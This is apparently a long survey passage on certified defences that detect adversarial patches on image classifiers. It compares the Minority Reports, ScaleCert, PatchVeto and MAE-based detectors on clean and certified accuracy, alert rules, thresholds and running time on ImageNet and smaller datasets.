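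Zhou and colleagues ran both rules on ImageNet with the same network, masks and 2% patch size, so readers can track how images change groups.

| Group | Strict rule | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, silent, certified | 69.3% | 42.4% |
| Correct, silent, not certified | 0% | 39.6% |
| Correct, alert | 13.2% | 0.5% |
| Wrong, alert | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| Wrong, silent | 6.6% | 17.2% |

The threshold reduces false alerts from 24.1% of the images to 0.8%. Clean accuracy without a false alert rises from 69.3% to 82.0%, half a point below the base classifier's accuracy. But 39.6% of the images now get neither an alert nor a certificate. The strict detector raised an alert on some of these (12.7% of all images) and certified the rest without an alert (26.9%). The images it had certified gain nothing from the threshold and lose their guarantee. With the threshold, the detector also misses nearly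 all of the classifier's own errors, and accuracy among images without an alert falls from 91.3% to 82.7%.

Papers often describe progress as closing "the gap between clean and certified accuracy". For the strict detector in the table, a paper that reports undefended accuracy shows a gap of 13.2 points (82.5% against 69.3%), and every image in that gap raises a false alert. For the detector with the threshold, a paper that reports clean accuracy without false alert shows a gap of 39.6 points (82.0% against 42.4%), and no image in that gap raises an alert. Users of the first detector would notice the gap every day, while users of the second would notice it only after an attack, if at all. Comparing the sizes of the two gaps therefore doesn't show which detector is better.

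The bounds for the strict rule don't hold for the detector with a threshold. Its $A-C$ is 40.1%, which under the strict rule would mean that at least two in five images raise a false alert, but fewer than one in a hundred do. Interpreting $A-C$ therefore requires knowing the alert rule. Under the strict rule, clean accuracy without a false alert can't be higher than certified accuracy, so if a paper on a strict detector reports a higher clean accuracy, it must be the undefended accuracy.

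### A detector that never alerts and one that always does

Two useless detectors are good test cases for the metrics. One returns the base classifier's label for every image and never raises an alert, and the other raises an alert on every image. The table compares their scores with the strict detector's on the invented set of 1,000 images. Certified accuracy here follows Zhou and colleagues' formula.

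| Metric | Never alerts | Strict rule | Always alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Clean accuracy without false alert | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| False alert rate, over all images | 0% | 22% | 100% |
| False alert rate, over correctly classified images | 0% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy among silent images | 80% | 89.7% | undefined (0 / 0) |
| Certified accuracy | 0% | 70% | 80% |

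A detector that never alerts is the unprotected classifier. It has the best possible clean accuracy without false alert, since it passes on every correct label. Certifying an image for it would require a proof that no patch can change the label. No such proof is available for an ordinary network, even if it labels every masked copy of the clean image correctly, because those predictions don't limit what the network does with the whole image once a patch is in it. Xiang and Mittal's rule approaches this detector as the threshold rises. In Zhou and colleagues' test, at a threshold of 0.9, the rule alerted on only 0.2% of clean images and certified 13.7%.

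The detector that always alerts misses no harmful image, so every image gets a certificate, even the misclassified ones. Certified accuracy is still 80%, because the formula counts only images that the base classifier gets right. In formal verification terms, the certificates are sound, meaning that none is false, and complete, meaning that every safe image has one. Zhou and colleagues know of no other certified detector that is complete. Completeness is worthless here because the detector never outputs a label.

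The always-alert detector has a certified accuracy of 80% or 0%, depending on the convention. McCoyd and colleagues and Xiang and Mittal count an image as certified only if the detector also raises no alert on its clean version, so the always-alert detector certifies nothing. Zhou and colleagues drop this requirement because their own detector certifies images on which it alerts. Their detector also has a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold produces more alerts, and at a threshold of 1 the detector alerts on every image.

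If certified accuracy doesn't require that the detector raise no alert on the clean image, it can exceed clean accuracy without false alert, and a smaller gap between undefended and certified accuracy is no longer evidence of fewer false alerts. For example, the always-alert detector has 80% undefended accuracy and 80% certified accuracy, so its gap is zero, but its clean accuracy without false alert is 0%.

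## What did the first results on small images show?

McCoyd and colleagues published the first certified patch detector, the Minority Reports defence, in April 2020. The name refers to the few masked predictions that an attacker can't influence, wherever they place the sticker. The defence already had a confidence threshold, so its results are pairs of clean and certified accuracy.

McCoyd and colleagues tested their method on three sets of small pictures with ten classes each: CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32×32 pixels), Fashion MNIST (grey pictures of clothing, 28×28) and MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28). They used a 5×5 patch throughout, to match other work of the time. A patch this size is a weaker threat to digits than to clothing. The attack that worked on half of the clothing pictures succeeded on 45% of the digits even with a larger 6×6 patch, and on 19% with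 a 4×4 patch.

### From masked copies to votes

The detector slides a 7×7 mask over the image one pixel at a time and classifies every masked copy. A 28×28 image has 22 mask positions per side, which requires 484 runs of the network, and a CIFAR-10 image requires 676. This much computation kept the method from being used on large images. The results form a prediction grid, in which each cell holds the network's confidence in each of the ten classes under one mask.

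A 5×5 mask would be enough to hide a 5×5 patch, but a 7×7 mask hides it completely at nine neighbouring positions, three across and three down. The predictions from these positions form a 3×3 cluster that the attacker can't influence, so the detector checks clusters instead of single predictions.

In the simple version, a cluster counts as a vote for a class if all nine predictions agree on it, and otherwise as an abstention. The full version uses confidence. It takes the nine confidences $p_1,\dots,p_9$ in a class, drops the lowest, averages the other eight and records a vote if the average reaches the threshold $\tau$:

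$$\frac{1}{8}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{9} p_k-\min_k p_k\right)\ge\tau.$$

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a confidence of 0.95 on eight masked copies of a cat image and 0.10 on the ninth. The average of all nine is 0.86, below a threshold of 0.9. Dropping the lowest value raises the average to 0.95, so the cluster votes for "cat" despite one bad prediction.

The votes and abstentions fill a second grid, the voting grid, which has 20×20 cells for the 28×28 pictures. If more than one class appears in the voting grid, the detector raises an alert. If only one class appears, with or without abstentions, the detector returns that class.

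### The certificate

An image passes certification if every cell of the voting grid holds a vote for the same class, with no abstentions. It counts towards certified accuracy if that class is also the true label.

The proof works like the one for the strict agreement rule, but with clusters instead of single masks. Wherever the sticker goes, all nine masks in some cluster hide it. Their confidences are the same as on the clean image, so that cluster still votes for the original class $c$. If the attacker makes any other cluster vote for another class, the detector raises an alert. Otherwise, it returns $c$.

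This argument has a gap at the edges of the picture if the grid is as McCoyd and colleagues describe it. The grid has 22 mask positions per side, so every mask lies inside the picture and only one completely hides a sticker in the corner. A 5×5 sticker fits in 576 places on a 28×28 picture, and 176 of these are less than two pixels from an edge, where no complete cluster of masks hides it. Masks that overhang the edge would close the gap, and because they hide less of the picture, most certified images would probably stay certified.

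An abstention breaks the proof, because the one cluster that hides the sticker may be the one that abstains. McCoyd and colleagues show a clean picture of a 3 that the network classifies as a 5 under a group of neighbouring masks. The simple version of the detector gets votes for both digits and raises a false alert. With $\tau=0.9$, the network's confidence in the 5 is too low, so those clusters abstain and the detector returns 3. The image is then classified correctly without an alert, but it isn't certified, because an attacker could put a sticker in the area where clusters abstain and go undetected.

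The remaining false alerts come from clean images like this one, but with worse prediction errors. On most clean digits, the predictions are unanimous or contain a few scattered errors. Scattered errors can't cause an alert, because a single wrong prediction never makes a cluster vote for the wrong class. A few clean digits have a large patch of neighbouring errors in the prediction grid, and if the network confidently predicts the same wrong class throughout a cluster, the detector raises a false alert.

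### Three operating points per dataset

McCoyd and colleagues define clean accuracy as "the images that when unmodified are classified correctly by class and as benign", so a false alert counts as a failure.

They ran four trials per dataset, each time setting aside a different random tenth of the training pictures for validation (5,000 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the other two) and training the network on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation across trials was 0.2 to 0.8 points for clean accuracy and 0.5 to 1.1 points for certified accuracy. It was smaller on the other two datasets. Drawing 5,000 pictures at random would by itself give a standard deviation of about 0.7 points at a certified accuracy of 62%, so training seems to have added little variation.

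The table gives all three operating points for each dataset. Raising the threshold $\tau$ reduces both alerts and certificates, so $\tau$ falls from the first row of each dataset to the third. The last two columns are calculated by subtraction.

| Dataset | Undefended accuracy | Clean accuracy without false alert | Certified accuracy | Undefended minus clean | Clean minus certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
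| CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.4% | 43.8% | 0.1 | 48.6 |
| | | 90.6% | 62.1% | 1.9 | 28.5 |
| | | 78.8% | 77.6% | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Fashion MNIST | 93.8% | 93.9% | 42.0% | −0.1 | 51.9 |
| | | 93.0% | 69.4% | 0.8 | 23.6 |
| | | 85.4% | 84.3% | 8.4 | 1.1 |
| MNIST | 99.6% | 99.4% | 64.2% | 0.2 | 35.2 |
| | | 99.0% | 75.8% | 0.6 | 23.2 |
| | | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5 | 0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy comes with clean accuracy 13.7 points below that of the base classifier alone. From the first row to the second, clean accuracy falls by 1.8 points and certified accuracy rises by 18.3. From the second to the third, clean accuracy falls by 11.8 points and certified accuracy rises by only 15.5. Fashion MNIST shows the same pattern, with clean accuracy falling by 0.9 points and then 7.6, while certified accuracy rises by 27.4 and then 14.9.

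The voting rule may explain this. As the threshold falls, clusters that had abstained begin to vote. At first, nearly all of them vote for the right class, which fills the last gaps in the voting grids of images that were already classified correctly without an alert. As the threshold falls further, clusters that predict a wrong class also start to vote, and each image where this happens triggers an alert.

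In the third row, the detector behaves almost like one with the strict agreement rule. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 98% of the images it classifies correctly without an alert. In the first row, users would hardly notice the detector, but it certifies fewer than half of the images.

The scores reflect when the work was done. The CIFAR-10 network had only 600,000 parameters, and McCoyd and colleagues trained it to 92.5% accuracy, while the developers of that design had reached 94.0%. Later papers give different figures for Minority Reports. For example, Huang and colleagues pair the base classifier's 92.5% with the 62.1% from the second row.

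### Why the loss of clean accuracy is not the false alert rate

The 13.7 points are approximately the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that the base classifier gets right and the detector then rejects. The match is not exact because the detector takes its label from the voting grid, and that label can differ from the base classifier's without causing an alert. If a right label becomes wrong in this way, which should be very rare, clean accuracy falls without a false alert. A wrong label can also become right, which raises clean accuracy and offsets part of the loss from false alerts.

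Such corrections are more likely, especially at a high threshold. Suppose a misleading fold makes the network call a pullover a coat with 55% confidence. Clusters where the fold is visible abstain. Where the masks hide it, the network may be 95% sure of "pullover", and only those clusters vote. In the first Fashion MNIST row, clean accuracy is 93.9%, compared with 93.8% for the undefended network. If both figures come from the same trained networks and pictures, the detector corrected more errors than it caused.

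The difference also leaves out alerts on the 7.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures that the base classifier gets wrong. In the third row, 21.2% of clean pictures either raise an alert or get a wrong label without one, so the false alert rate over all clean pictures is at most 21.2% and probably at least about 14%.

### Training on masked pictures

All these results depend on a network that can recognise partly hidden objects. During training, McCoyd and colleagues hid a randomly placed square in every picture. They also gave the network an extra input marking the hidden pixels, and replaced its convolutions, the layers that scan the picture for local patterns, with a version designed for missing pixels.

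They also tried the defence without this training and called it "extremely ineffective", but give no figures for that test. Traffic-sign experiments by Saxena and colleagues suggest how large the effect can be, although they concern recovery rather than detection. With their larger network, of the common ResNet-50 type, training on masked signs raised the share of certified signs from 4.8% to 60.0%.

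In both cases, the training barely changed accuracy on whole pictures. The ResNet-50's accuracy, measured without the defence, fell from 99.2% to 97.9%. McCoyd and colleagues measured no change on CIFAR-10, a loss of 0.3 points on Fashion MNIST and a gain of 0.05 points on MNIST, all within the variation between trials. The 13.7 points lost on CIFAR-10 therefore come from the alert rule, not from a weaker base classifier.

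### The interval-bound defence

McCoyd and colleagues compared their results with the first certified defence against patches, which had appeared a month earlier. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, had begun by breaking two defences that rely on typical features of patches. With a 42×42 patch on ImageNet, accuracy under attack fell from 78% to 14% for one and from 56% to 13% for the other once the attack took the defence into account. (The fall from about 70% to about 50% that Li and colleagues report for such defences seems to mix up these results. Chiang and colleagues give the two numbers as the rounded starting points of the two defences, and both ended near 10%.)

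Their own defence uses no masks. It computes how far a patch could move the network's output, a technique called interval bound propagation. For one patch position, every pixel inside the patch may take any value from 0 to 1, and every pixel outside keeps its value. The method then works out a range for each unit of the network, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ have ranges with midpoints $m$ and half-widths $r$, the outputs have

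$$m'=Wm+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The certificate holds for that position if the lowest possible score of the true label is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other label. The procedure then repeats this for each of the 784 places where a 5×5 patch fits on a CIFAR-10 picture.

The ranges are valid but often much too wide, because the method treats the units of a layer as if they could vary independently. If two units both copy the same pixel, their difference is always zero, yet the method allows anything from −1 to 1. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the ranges narrow, which reduced accuracy far more than masked training did. With ordinary training, their largest CIFAR-10 network classifies about 89% of clean pictures correctly. With training for the certificate, it classified 47.8% correctly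 and certified 30.3%. They thought the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

The interval-bound defence is a recovery method, so at least 30.3% of the pictures still get the correct label under any 5×5 patch. Minority Reports certifies 77.6% in its third row, but those pictures might all produce alerts instead. Because recovery implies detection, the two figures can be compared for a user who only needs to know that something is wrong, but not for one who needs the label.

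Interval bounds were also a weak baseline. In the same year, Levine and Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* presented a recovery method that classifies 32 copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, each showing only a strip four pixels wide, and returns the label with the most votes. A 5×5 patch can touch at most eight of the strips, so it can take at most eight votes from the leading label and add eight to a rival. The patch therefore cannot change the result if the leading label is ahead by more than 16 votes.

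| Defence on CIFAR-10, 5×5 patch | Guaranteed under attack | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | correct label | 47.8% | 30.3% |
| Levine and Feizi | correct label | 83.8% | 57.6% |
| McCoyd and colleagues, highest threshold | correct label or alert | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| McCoyd and colleagues, middle threshold | correct label or alert | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| McCoyd and colleagues, lowest threshold | correct label or alert | 78.8% | 77.6% |

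The clean accuracies can be compared, since the recovery methods never raise an alert and McCoyd and colleagues count alerts as failures. The networks and test pictures differ, so small differences mean little. At the middle threshold, the detector is only 6.8 points ahead of Levine and Feizi in clean accuracy and 4.5 points ahead in certified accuracy, and its guarantee is weaker. At the lowest threshold, its certified accuracy is 20 points higher and its clean accuracy is 5 points lower. Much of the detector's lead over interval bounds therefore came from the weakness of interval bounds, and less from certifying only detection.

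## How did certified detection reach ImageNet, and with what scores?

Researchers usually scale ImageNet photographs to 224×224 pixels, 49 times the area of a CIFAR-10 picture. Minority Reports, McCoyd and colleagues' detector, classifies a masked copy of the image for every position of its mask. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) estimated that, with a 2% patch, this would take 36,481 runs of the network per photograph, or about 49 seconds on a V100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 50,000 validation images would occupy one V100 for about four weeks.

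A 2% patch is 32 pixels wide, and the mask is two pixels wider. The 34-pixel mask moves one pixel at a time, so it has 191 positions across and 191 down, or 36,481 in total.

A proof that needs only one mask to hide the patch can manage with far fewer. A patch of width $p$ lies inside a mask of width $m$ if it starts at most $m-p$ pixels after the mask does. Neighbouring masks can therefore start $m-p+1$ pixels apart without leaving a gap. An image of width $n$ then needs

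$$k=\left\lceil\frac{n-m}{m-p+1}\right\rceil+1$$

masks in each direction, or $k^2$ in all. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image:

| Mask width (pixels) | Share of image hidden | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 2.3% | 4,225 |
| 48 | 4.6% | 144 |
| 64 | 8.2% | 36 |
| 96 | 18.4% | 9 |

Using fewer masks means running the network fewer times, but each mask then hides more of the picture, so the network must be more accurate on incomplete pictures. Four papers from 2021 and 2022 got certified detection to work on ImageNet, and these are their published scores at a 2% patch.

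| Work | Base classifier | What the detector hides | Clean accuracy as published | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Mittal, threshold 0.5 | BagNet-33 | cells of the feature map | 60.9% | 39.0% |
| Han and colleagues | ResNet-50 | pixels | 58.5% | 55.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | ViT | tokens | 81.8% | 67.2% |
| Li and colleagues | MAE | tokens | 83.7% | 74.6% |

The first two clean accuracies count a false alert as a failure and the last two ignore alerts, so the column mixes two measures. The scores are also dated. In 2025 Zhou and colleagues reported 82.0% for the same patch size, with a detector that also certifies images on which it raises an alert.

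### Masking features instead of pixels

A convolutional network first turns an image into a feature map, a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers about one region of the image. A short last step turns the grid into a label. Nearly all the computing happens in the first step. Xiang and Mittal run that step once per image and apply the masks to the grid, so each masked prediction repeats only the last step.

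An ordinary deep network doesn't allow this, because each cell depends on most of the image and a single patch can change the whole grid. Xiang and Mittal therefore use BagNet-33, a network whose cells each depend on a square of only 33×33 pixels. If those squares start $s$ pixels apart and are $r$ pixels wide, a patch of width $p$ can reach at most

$$w=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil$$

cells per side. BagNet-33 has $s=8$, so a 32-pixel patch reaches 64 / 8 = 8 cells. An 8×8 mask has 17 positions in each direction on the 24×24 grid, or 289 in all.

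A single masked prediction triggers an alert if it disagrees with the label for the whole image and its confidence exceeds the threshold $\tau$, whereas Minority Reports uses clusters of neighbouring masks. Certification requires all 289 masked predictions to be correct with confidence above $\tau$.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy, in that order, for each threshold. The patch covers 2% of each ImageNet or ImageNette image and 2.4% of each CIFAR-10 image. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes.

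| Threshold $\tau$ | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 62.9 / 28.0 | 96.9 / 87.7 | 84.8 / 68.9 |
| 0.7 | 62.7 / 32.0 | 96.6 / 90.2 | 82.5 / 71.7 |
| 0.6 | 62.1 / 35.5 | 96.1 / 91.8 | 80.2 / 74.3 |
| 0.5 | 60.9 / 39.0 | 95.3 / 92.9 | 78.0 / 76.3 |
| 0.3 | 56.1 / 45.4 | | |

On ImageNet, going from 0.8 to 0.5 raises certified accuracy by 11.0 points and lowers clean accuracy by 2.0 points. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 raises certified accuracy by another 6.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 4.8. McCoyd and colleagues had found the same diminishing returns on small images.

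Xiang and Mittal use the last row to compare detection with recovery. PatchGuard, an earlier recovery method from their group, had a clean accuracy of 54.6% and a certified accuracy of 26.0%. At about the same clean accuracy, the detector's certified accuracy is 19.4 points higher, though detection is a weaker guarantee than recovery.

On CIFAR-10, the row for 0.5 is close to the best certified result of Minority Reports (78.8 / 77.6), which Xiang and Mittal say takes 100 times as much computation as their method. Feature masking therefore avoided most of that computation with very little loss in performance on small images.

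Accuracy remained a problem on ImageNet. BagNet-33 classifies only about 63% of ImageNet photographs correctly even without a defence, because it adds up evidence from small squares and can't use how distant parts of an object fit together. The certificate then requires confidence above the threshold for one class out of 1,000, under every mask. Image size can't be the explanation, because the detector certifies over 90% of the ImageNette photographs, which are just as large.

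Zhou and colleagues later applied the same alert rule to an MAE transformer, using 36 pixel masks. At a threshold of 0.5, the transformer certified 61.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 39.0% for BagNet-33. I think the network caused most of the shortfall in the table.

### Keeping only the strongest early signals

Han and colleagues went back to masking pixels and to an ordinary network, ResNet-50. They started from the observation that a small patch overrides the evidence in a whole photograph by producing very strong signals in the network's first layers.

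To check this, they marked the 200 most active positions in the first layer's feature map for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. On about three quarters of the patched images, these positions formed a single cluster, while most clean images had three clusters or more. Hiding the clustered positions lowered accuracy on clean images by about one point and raised it on patched images by 59 points.

They call such positions superficial important neurons, and the detector uses them as follows.

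1. Run the first layers, add up the activity at each position over all channels, keep the top 10% to 20% of positions and discard the rest.
2. Trace back which pixels feed the positions that remain. The other pixels have no effect on the output.
3. Place masks only where they overlap those pixels, and repeat the first step for every masked copy.
4. Compare the masked predictions with the prediction for the whole image.

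The masks are two pixels wider than the patch, so each mask in a 3×3 block of neighbouring masks hides it, as in Minority Reports. The detector raises an alert if all masks in such a block give the same label and that label differs from the whole-image label, or if the majority of masked predictions differs from the whole-image label. It ignores other disagreements. An image passes certification if every masked prediction equals the true label.

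Han and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with the discarding step and with random occlusions, and averaged the results over ten trials. They list these scores next to their figures for Xiang and Mittal's detector:

| Patch size | ScaleCert, clean / certified | Xiang and Mittal's detector, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.8 / 60.4 | 61.8 / 36.3 |
| 2% | 58.5 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 33.9 |
| 3% | 56.4 / 52.8 | 61.5 / 31.1 |

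The detector in the right-hand column can do better than the scores shown there. Xiang and Mittal's table includes an operating point at 2% with higher clean accuracy (62.1%) and higher certified accuracy (35.5%), and their lowest threshold gives 56.1% clean and 45.4% certified accuracy. Compared with that lowest threshold, ScaleCert's lead in certified accuracy is 10 points rather than 21.5, and its clean accuracy is 2.4 points higher, which is still a large improvement for one year.

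Clean and certified accuracy are close together in the ScaleCert column, and Han and colleagues present this as the first large reduction of the gap between them. In the 1% setting the gap is 2.4 points, but clean accuracy is 12.2 points below the 75.0% that the same network reaches when nothing is masked and no alert is possible.

The explanation for the lower cost also needs a second look. Han and colleagues say that discarding weak positions leaves fewer places to mask, and they also merge neighbouring masks that overlap strongly. For a 2% patch they report these settings:

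| Masks per image | Mask width (pixels) | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77 | 219 ms | 62.5% | 56.6% |
| 36 | 64 | 306 ms | 59.8% | 55.2% |
| 64 | 58 | 508 ms | 61.1% | 56.0% |

Substituting 77, 64 and 58 into the formula for $k$ gives exactly 25, 36 and 64 masks for the whole photograph. So in these timings, discarding weak positions seems to have ruled out no masks, and the saving came from making the masks larger. This fits the paper's finding that the strong positions in clean images lie in several clusters, so almost any large mask overlaps some of them.

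Han and colleagues also credit the discarding step with removing stray wrong predictions. A test by Huang and colleagues casts some doubt on how much that step helped. They adapted Minority Reports to 144 larger masks and ran it on a ResNet-50 with no discarding and no retraining. It certified 56.0% of ImageNet images at a 2% patch, slightly more than ScaleCert's 55.4%. But their ResNet-50 was more accurate than ScaleCert's without a defense (80.6% against about 75%), so the comparison doesn't show that discarding is useless.

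### The objection to ScaleCert's guarantee

Zhou and colleagues list ScaleCert among the detectors with a guarantee of catching every harmful patched image, but add that ScaleCert's guarantee is not deterministic. They consider its certificate weaker in theory because the ScaleCert paper shows how the strategy might break. They don't say which part of the paper they mean, and two passages fit that description.

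Han and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the strong early signals and designs a patch to avoid them. They added a penalty for first-layer activity to the attack. Without the penalty, 85.6% of attacks succeeded, and the search for clustered positions gave the right result in 99.8% of cases. With the strongest penalty, the search was right in only 82.1% of cases, but only 7.9% of attacks succeeded. At a tenth of that penalty, 76.5% of attacks still succeeded and the search was right in 88.6% of cases, so a patch can evade the search and still do harm.

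This is evidence against a rule of thumb about what patches look like. It doesn't contradict the certificate, because the paper's theorem allows any patch content and doesn't require strong signals.

In the other passage, which concerns the certificate directly, Han and colleagues write that their algorithm "may be incapable of rare examples that violate our assumption". The most likely weak point is the skipping of masks. The proof assumes that a mask can be skipped safely because it covers only pixels with no effect on the output. But the detector chooses the strongest positions again for each masked copy. Early layers respond strongly to edges, so a position at the mask's sharp border could displace one of the positions chosen before. The output might then change, although the detector never checked that mask. Han and colleagues try to prevent this by giving the hidden area the lowest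 value in the feature map, but whether this always works depends on how they treat positions that lie partly under the mask.

Merging may also cause a problem, because with 25 large masks some patches lie completely under only one of them, leaving no 3×3 block to agree on the true label. Unless the detector treats that one mask as a complete block, it returns the majority label, which is the attacker's. The strict agreement rule avoids both problems because it runs every mask and raises an alert if any one disagrees. ScaleCert's certified accuracies are best read as conditional on these steps working as intended.

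### Dropping tokens from a transformer

Huang and colleagues made the most important change, which was to the network. The method first appeared in 2021, and Li and colleagues call that version PatchVeto.

The vision transformer that Huang and colleagues used adds a class token to the 196 tokens that make up the image. In each layer, every token is updated with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, and the network predicts the label from the final class token. To hide a region, they set the weights on its tokens to zero in every layer, so nothing an attacker puts there can affect the class token. This also avoids covering the region with a grey rectangle, which a convolutional network would process like any other object in the scene.

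The ImageNet evaluation used a network that others had already trained, with 81.8% undefended accuracy, and applied the strict agreement rule to its predictions, including the one for the whole image. Without retraining, this certified 72.0% of images when the mask hid 2×2 tokens, 67.2% at 3×3 (a patch covering 2% of the image) and 37.1% at 8×8 (a patch covering a quarter of the image).

The adapted Minority Reports on ResNet-50 used the same number of masks as the transformer and had nearly the same undefended accuracy, so comparing the two helps isolate the effect of the architecture. The transformer certified 11 points more at a 2% patch (67.2% against 56.0%) and 13 points more at 25% (37.1% against 24.1%). Convolutional networks lose more accuracy when part of the picture is missing. Zhou and colleagues later found a similar ranking with a 16-pixel patch and the strict rule, certifying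 61.1% for a ResNet and 68.9% for a ViT, whose undefended accuracies were 80.4% and 81.7%.

Huang and colleagues also tested on GTSRB (German traffic signs), Food-101 (photographs of 101 dishes) and CIFAR-10, with and without retraining on pictures with randomly hidden parts. The trust-domain column gives results for a 2% patch.

| Dataset | Retrained | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 25% patch | Accuracy in the trust domain |
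|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 98.7% | 90.1% | 48.5% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 98.8% | 92.8% | 55.9% | 99.8% |
| Food-101 | no | 86.5% | 72.3% | 36.6% | 96.5% |
| Food-101 | yes | 83.4% | 67.6% | 42.3% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet | no | 81.8% | 67.2% | 37.1% | 91.4% |
| ImageNet | yes | 82.7% | 69.4% | 45.6% | 91.4% |
| GTSRB | no | 97.4% | 40.9% | 6.7% | 99.0% |
| GTSRB | yes | 97.1% | 70.3% | 28.3% | 98.8% |

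The ImageNet rows show why later papers quote both 67.2% and 69.4% for the same method at the same patch size. For GTSRB with a 2% patch, a summary table in Huang and colleagues' paper gives 99.89% clean and 83.71% certified accuracy, but their detailed table gives 97.09% and 70.33%. Zhou and colleagues noticed the conflict and used the detailed figures, as the table here does.

Retraining raised certified accuracy on traffic signs by 29 points at a 2% patch. Huang and colleagues suggest that the signs are hard because each one fills most of its picture, so nearly every mask removes part of it. Dishes and ImageNet objects often have space around them, and the pretrained network already handled the masks on those images. On Food-101, retraining lowered certified accuracy by 4.7 points at a 2% patch but raised it by 5.7 points at 25%. Huang and colleagues think their training settings may not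 have suited the transformer.

Huang and colleagues point out that accuracy in the trust domain, meaning among images that raise no alert, stays high and rises as the patch grows. On ImageNet without retraining, it went from 89.7% at a 0.5% patch to 94.8% at 25%, while the share of images without an alert fell from 80.3% to 39.1%. Both changes occur because predictions under larger masks agree only on the easiest photographs. Huang and colleagues conclude that the detector remains usable against strong attackers, but at the largest patch size its users would get an answer for fewer than two photographs in five.

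Their last argument is about small objects. They ranked ImageNet photographs by how much of the picture the object's bounding box fills, and looked at the fifth with the smallest objects. Against a 2.4% patch, their detector certified 51.0% of these photographs, compared with 18.7% for the recovery method PatchGuard and 11.0% for Levine and Feizi's. Recovery methods of this kind classify from small fragments, most of which miss a small object, whereas a detector's masked copies show nearly the whole scene.

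### The same rule with better-trained networks

Li and colleagues kept the token masks and the strict rule but replaced the trained network with DeiT and MAE, without retraining either. Both models have the same size and token width as Huang and colleagues' ViT.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. The "MAE, bands" column is for a faster variant that hides a full-height vertical band instead of a square.

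| Tokens hidden per side | Largest patch (pixels) | Square masks | ViT | DeiT | MAE | Band masks | MAE, bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 169 | 72.0% | 75.0% | 77.7% | 13 | 74.5% |
| 3 | 33 | 144 | 67.2% | 71.4% | 74.6% | 12 | 70.6% |
| 4 | 49 | 121 | 61.9% | 67.4% | 70.9% | 11 | 66.2% |
| 5 | 65 | 100 | 56.4% | 63.2% | 67.2% | 10 | 61.6% |
| 6 | 81 | 81 | 50.5% | 58.6% | 62.9% | 9 | 56.8% |
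| 7 | 97 | 64 | 44.1% | 53.8% | 58.4% | 8 | 52.1% |
| 8 | 113 | 49 | 37.1% | 48.4% | 53.4% | 7 | 46.7% |

ViT and DeiT have the same design and almost the same undefended accuracy (81.8% and 81.9%), so DeiT's gains over ViT, from 3.0 points at the top of the table to 11.3 at the bottom, come from its training. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to DeiT's more heavily altered training images. The alterations include blanking out random rectangles, which is close to what a mask does.

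MAE adds another 2.7 to 5.0 points. Part of this gain comes from higher accuracy on whole images, since MAE classifies 83.7% of them correctly, 1.8 points more than DeiT. The rest presumably comes from training with missing tokens.

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to about 16 points over Huang and colleagues. That figure comes from the bottom row, where the patch covers a quarter of the photograph. At the usual patch size of 2%, the improvement is 7.4 points, or 5.2 over Huang and colleagues' retrained network.

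MAE has remained a common choice. For *MRCert*, in 2026, Zhou and colleagues still build on a vision transformer with MAE's pretrained weights.

A vertical band two tokens wide hides any patch up to 17 pixels wide at any vertical position, so the band variant only has to move its masks horizontally and needs 13 positions instead of 169. Each band hides 28 of the 196 tokens, whereas a 2×2 square hides four, and this lowers MAE's certified accuracy by 3.2 points. The loss is 6.7 points in the bottom row of the table, where a band removes 112 tokens. Even so, MAE with bands certifies more images than the ViT with squares in every row.

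With bands, unlike squares, the certificate also covers patches of any height, such as a vertical strip of tape from the top edge to the bottom, provided the patch is narrow enough to fit in the band. It doesn't cover a horizontal strip.

### Seconds per image

The table below lists times per ImageNet image from three papers, and the last column multiplies each time by the 50,000 validation images. The papers used different machines and programs, so only large differences are meaningful.

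| Detector | Masks per image | Seconds per image | Whole validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports, as Han and colleagues estimate it | 36,481 | 49 | 28 days |
| Li and colleagues, square masks | 169 | 0.92 | 13 hours |
| Han and colleagues, largest masks | 25 | 0.22 | 3 hours |
| Zhou and colleagues, strict rule | 36 | 0.16 | 2 hours |
| Li and colleagues, band masks | 13 | 0.11 | 1.5 hours |

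The number of masks explains most of the range. Li and colleagues measured 0.92 seconds for both Huang and colleagues' detector and their own, as expected, since both run 169 masked copies through a network of the same size.

The running time limits use as well as testing, because a deployed detector has to run the same masks on each new image. It can stop as soon as one masked prediction disagrees, since that is enough to raise an alert, but it has to run every mask before it can return a label without one. Most clean images raise no alert, so stopping early saves little time in ordinary operation. At 0.92 seconds per image, the detector handles about one image per second, and at 0.11 seconds about nine. Huang and colleagues suggest that a system with tight time limits could use a faster method for most video frames and save certified detection for the critical ones.

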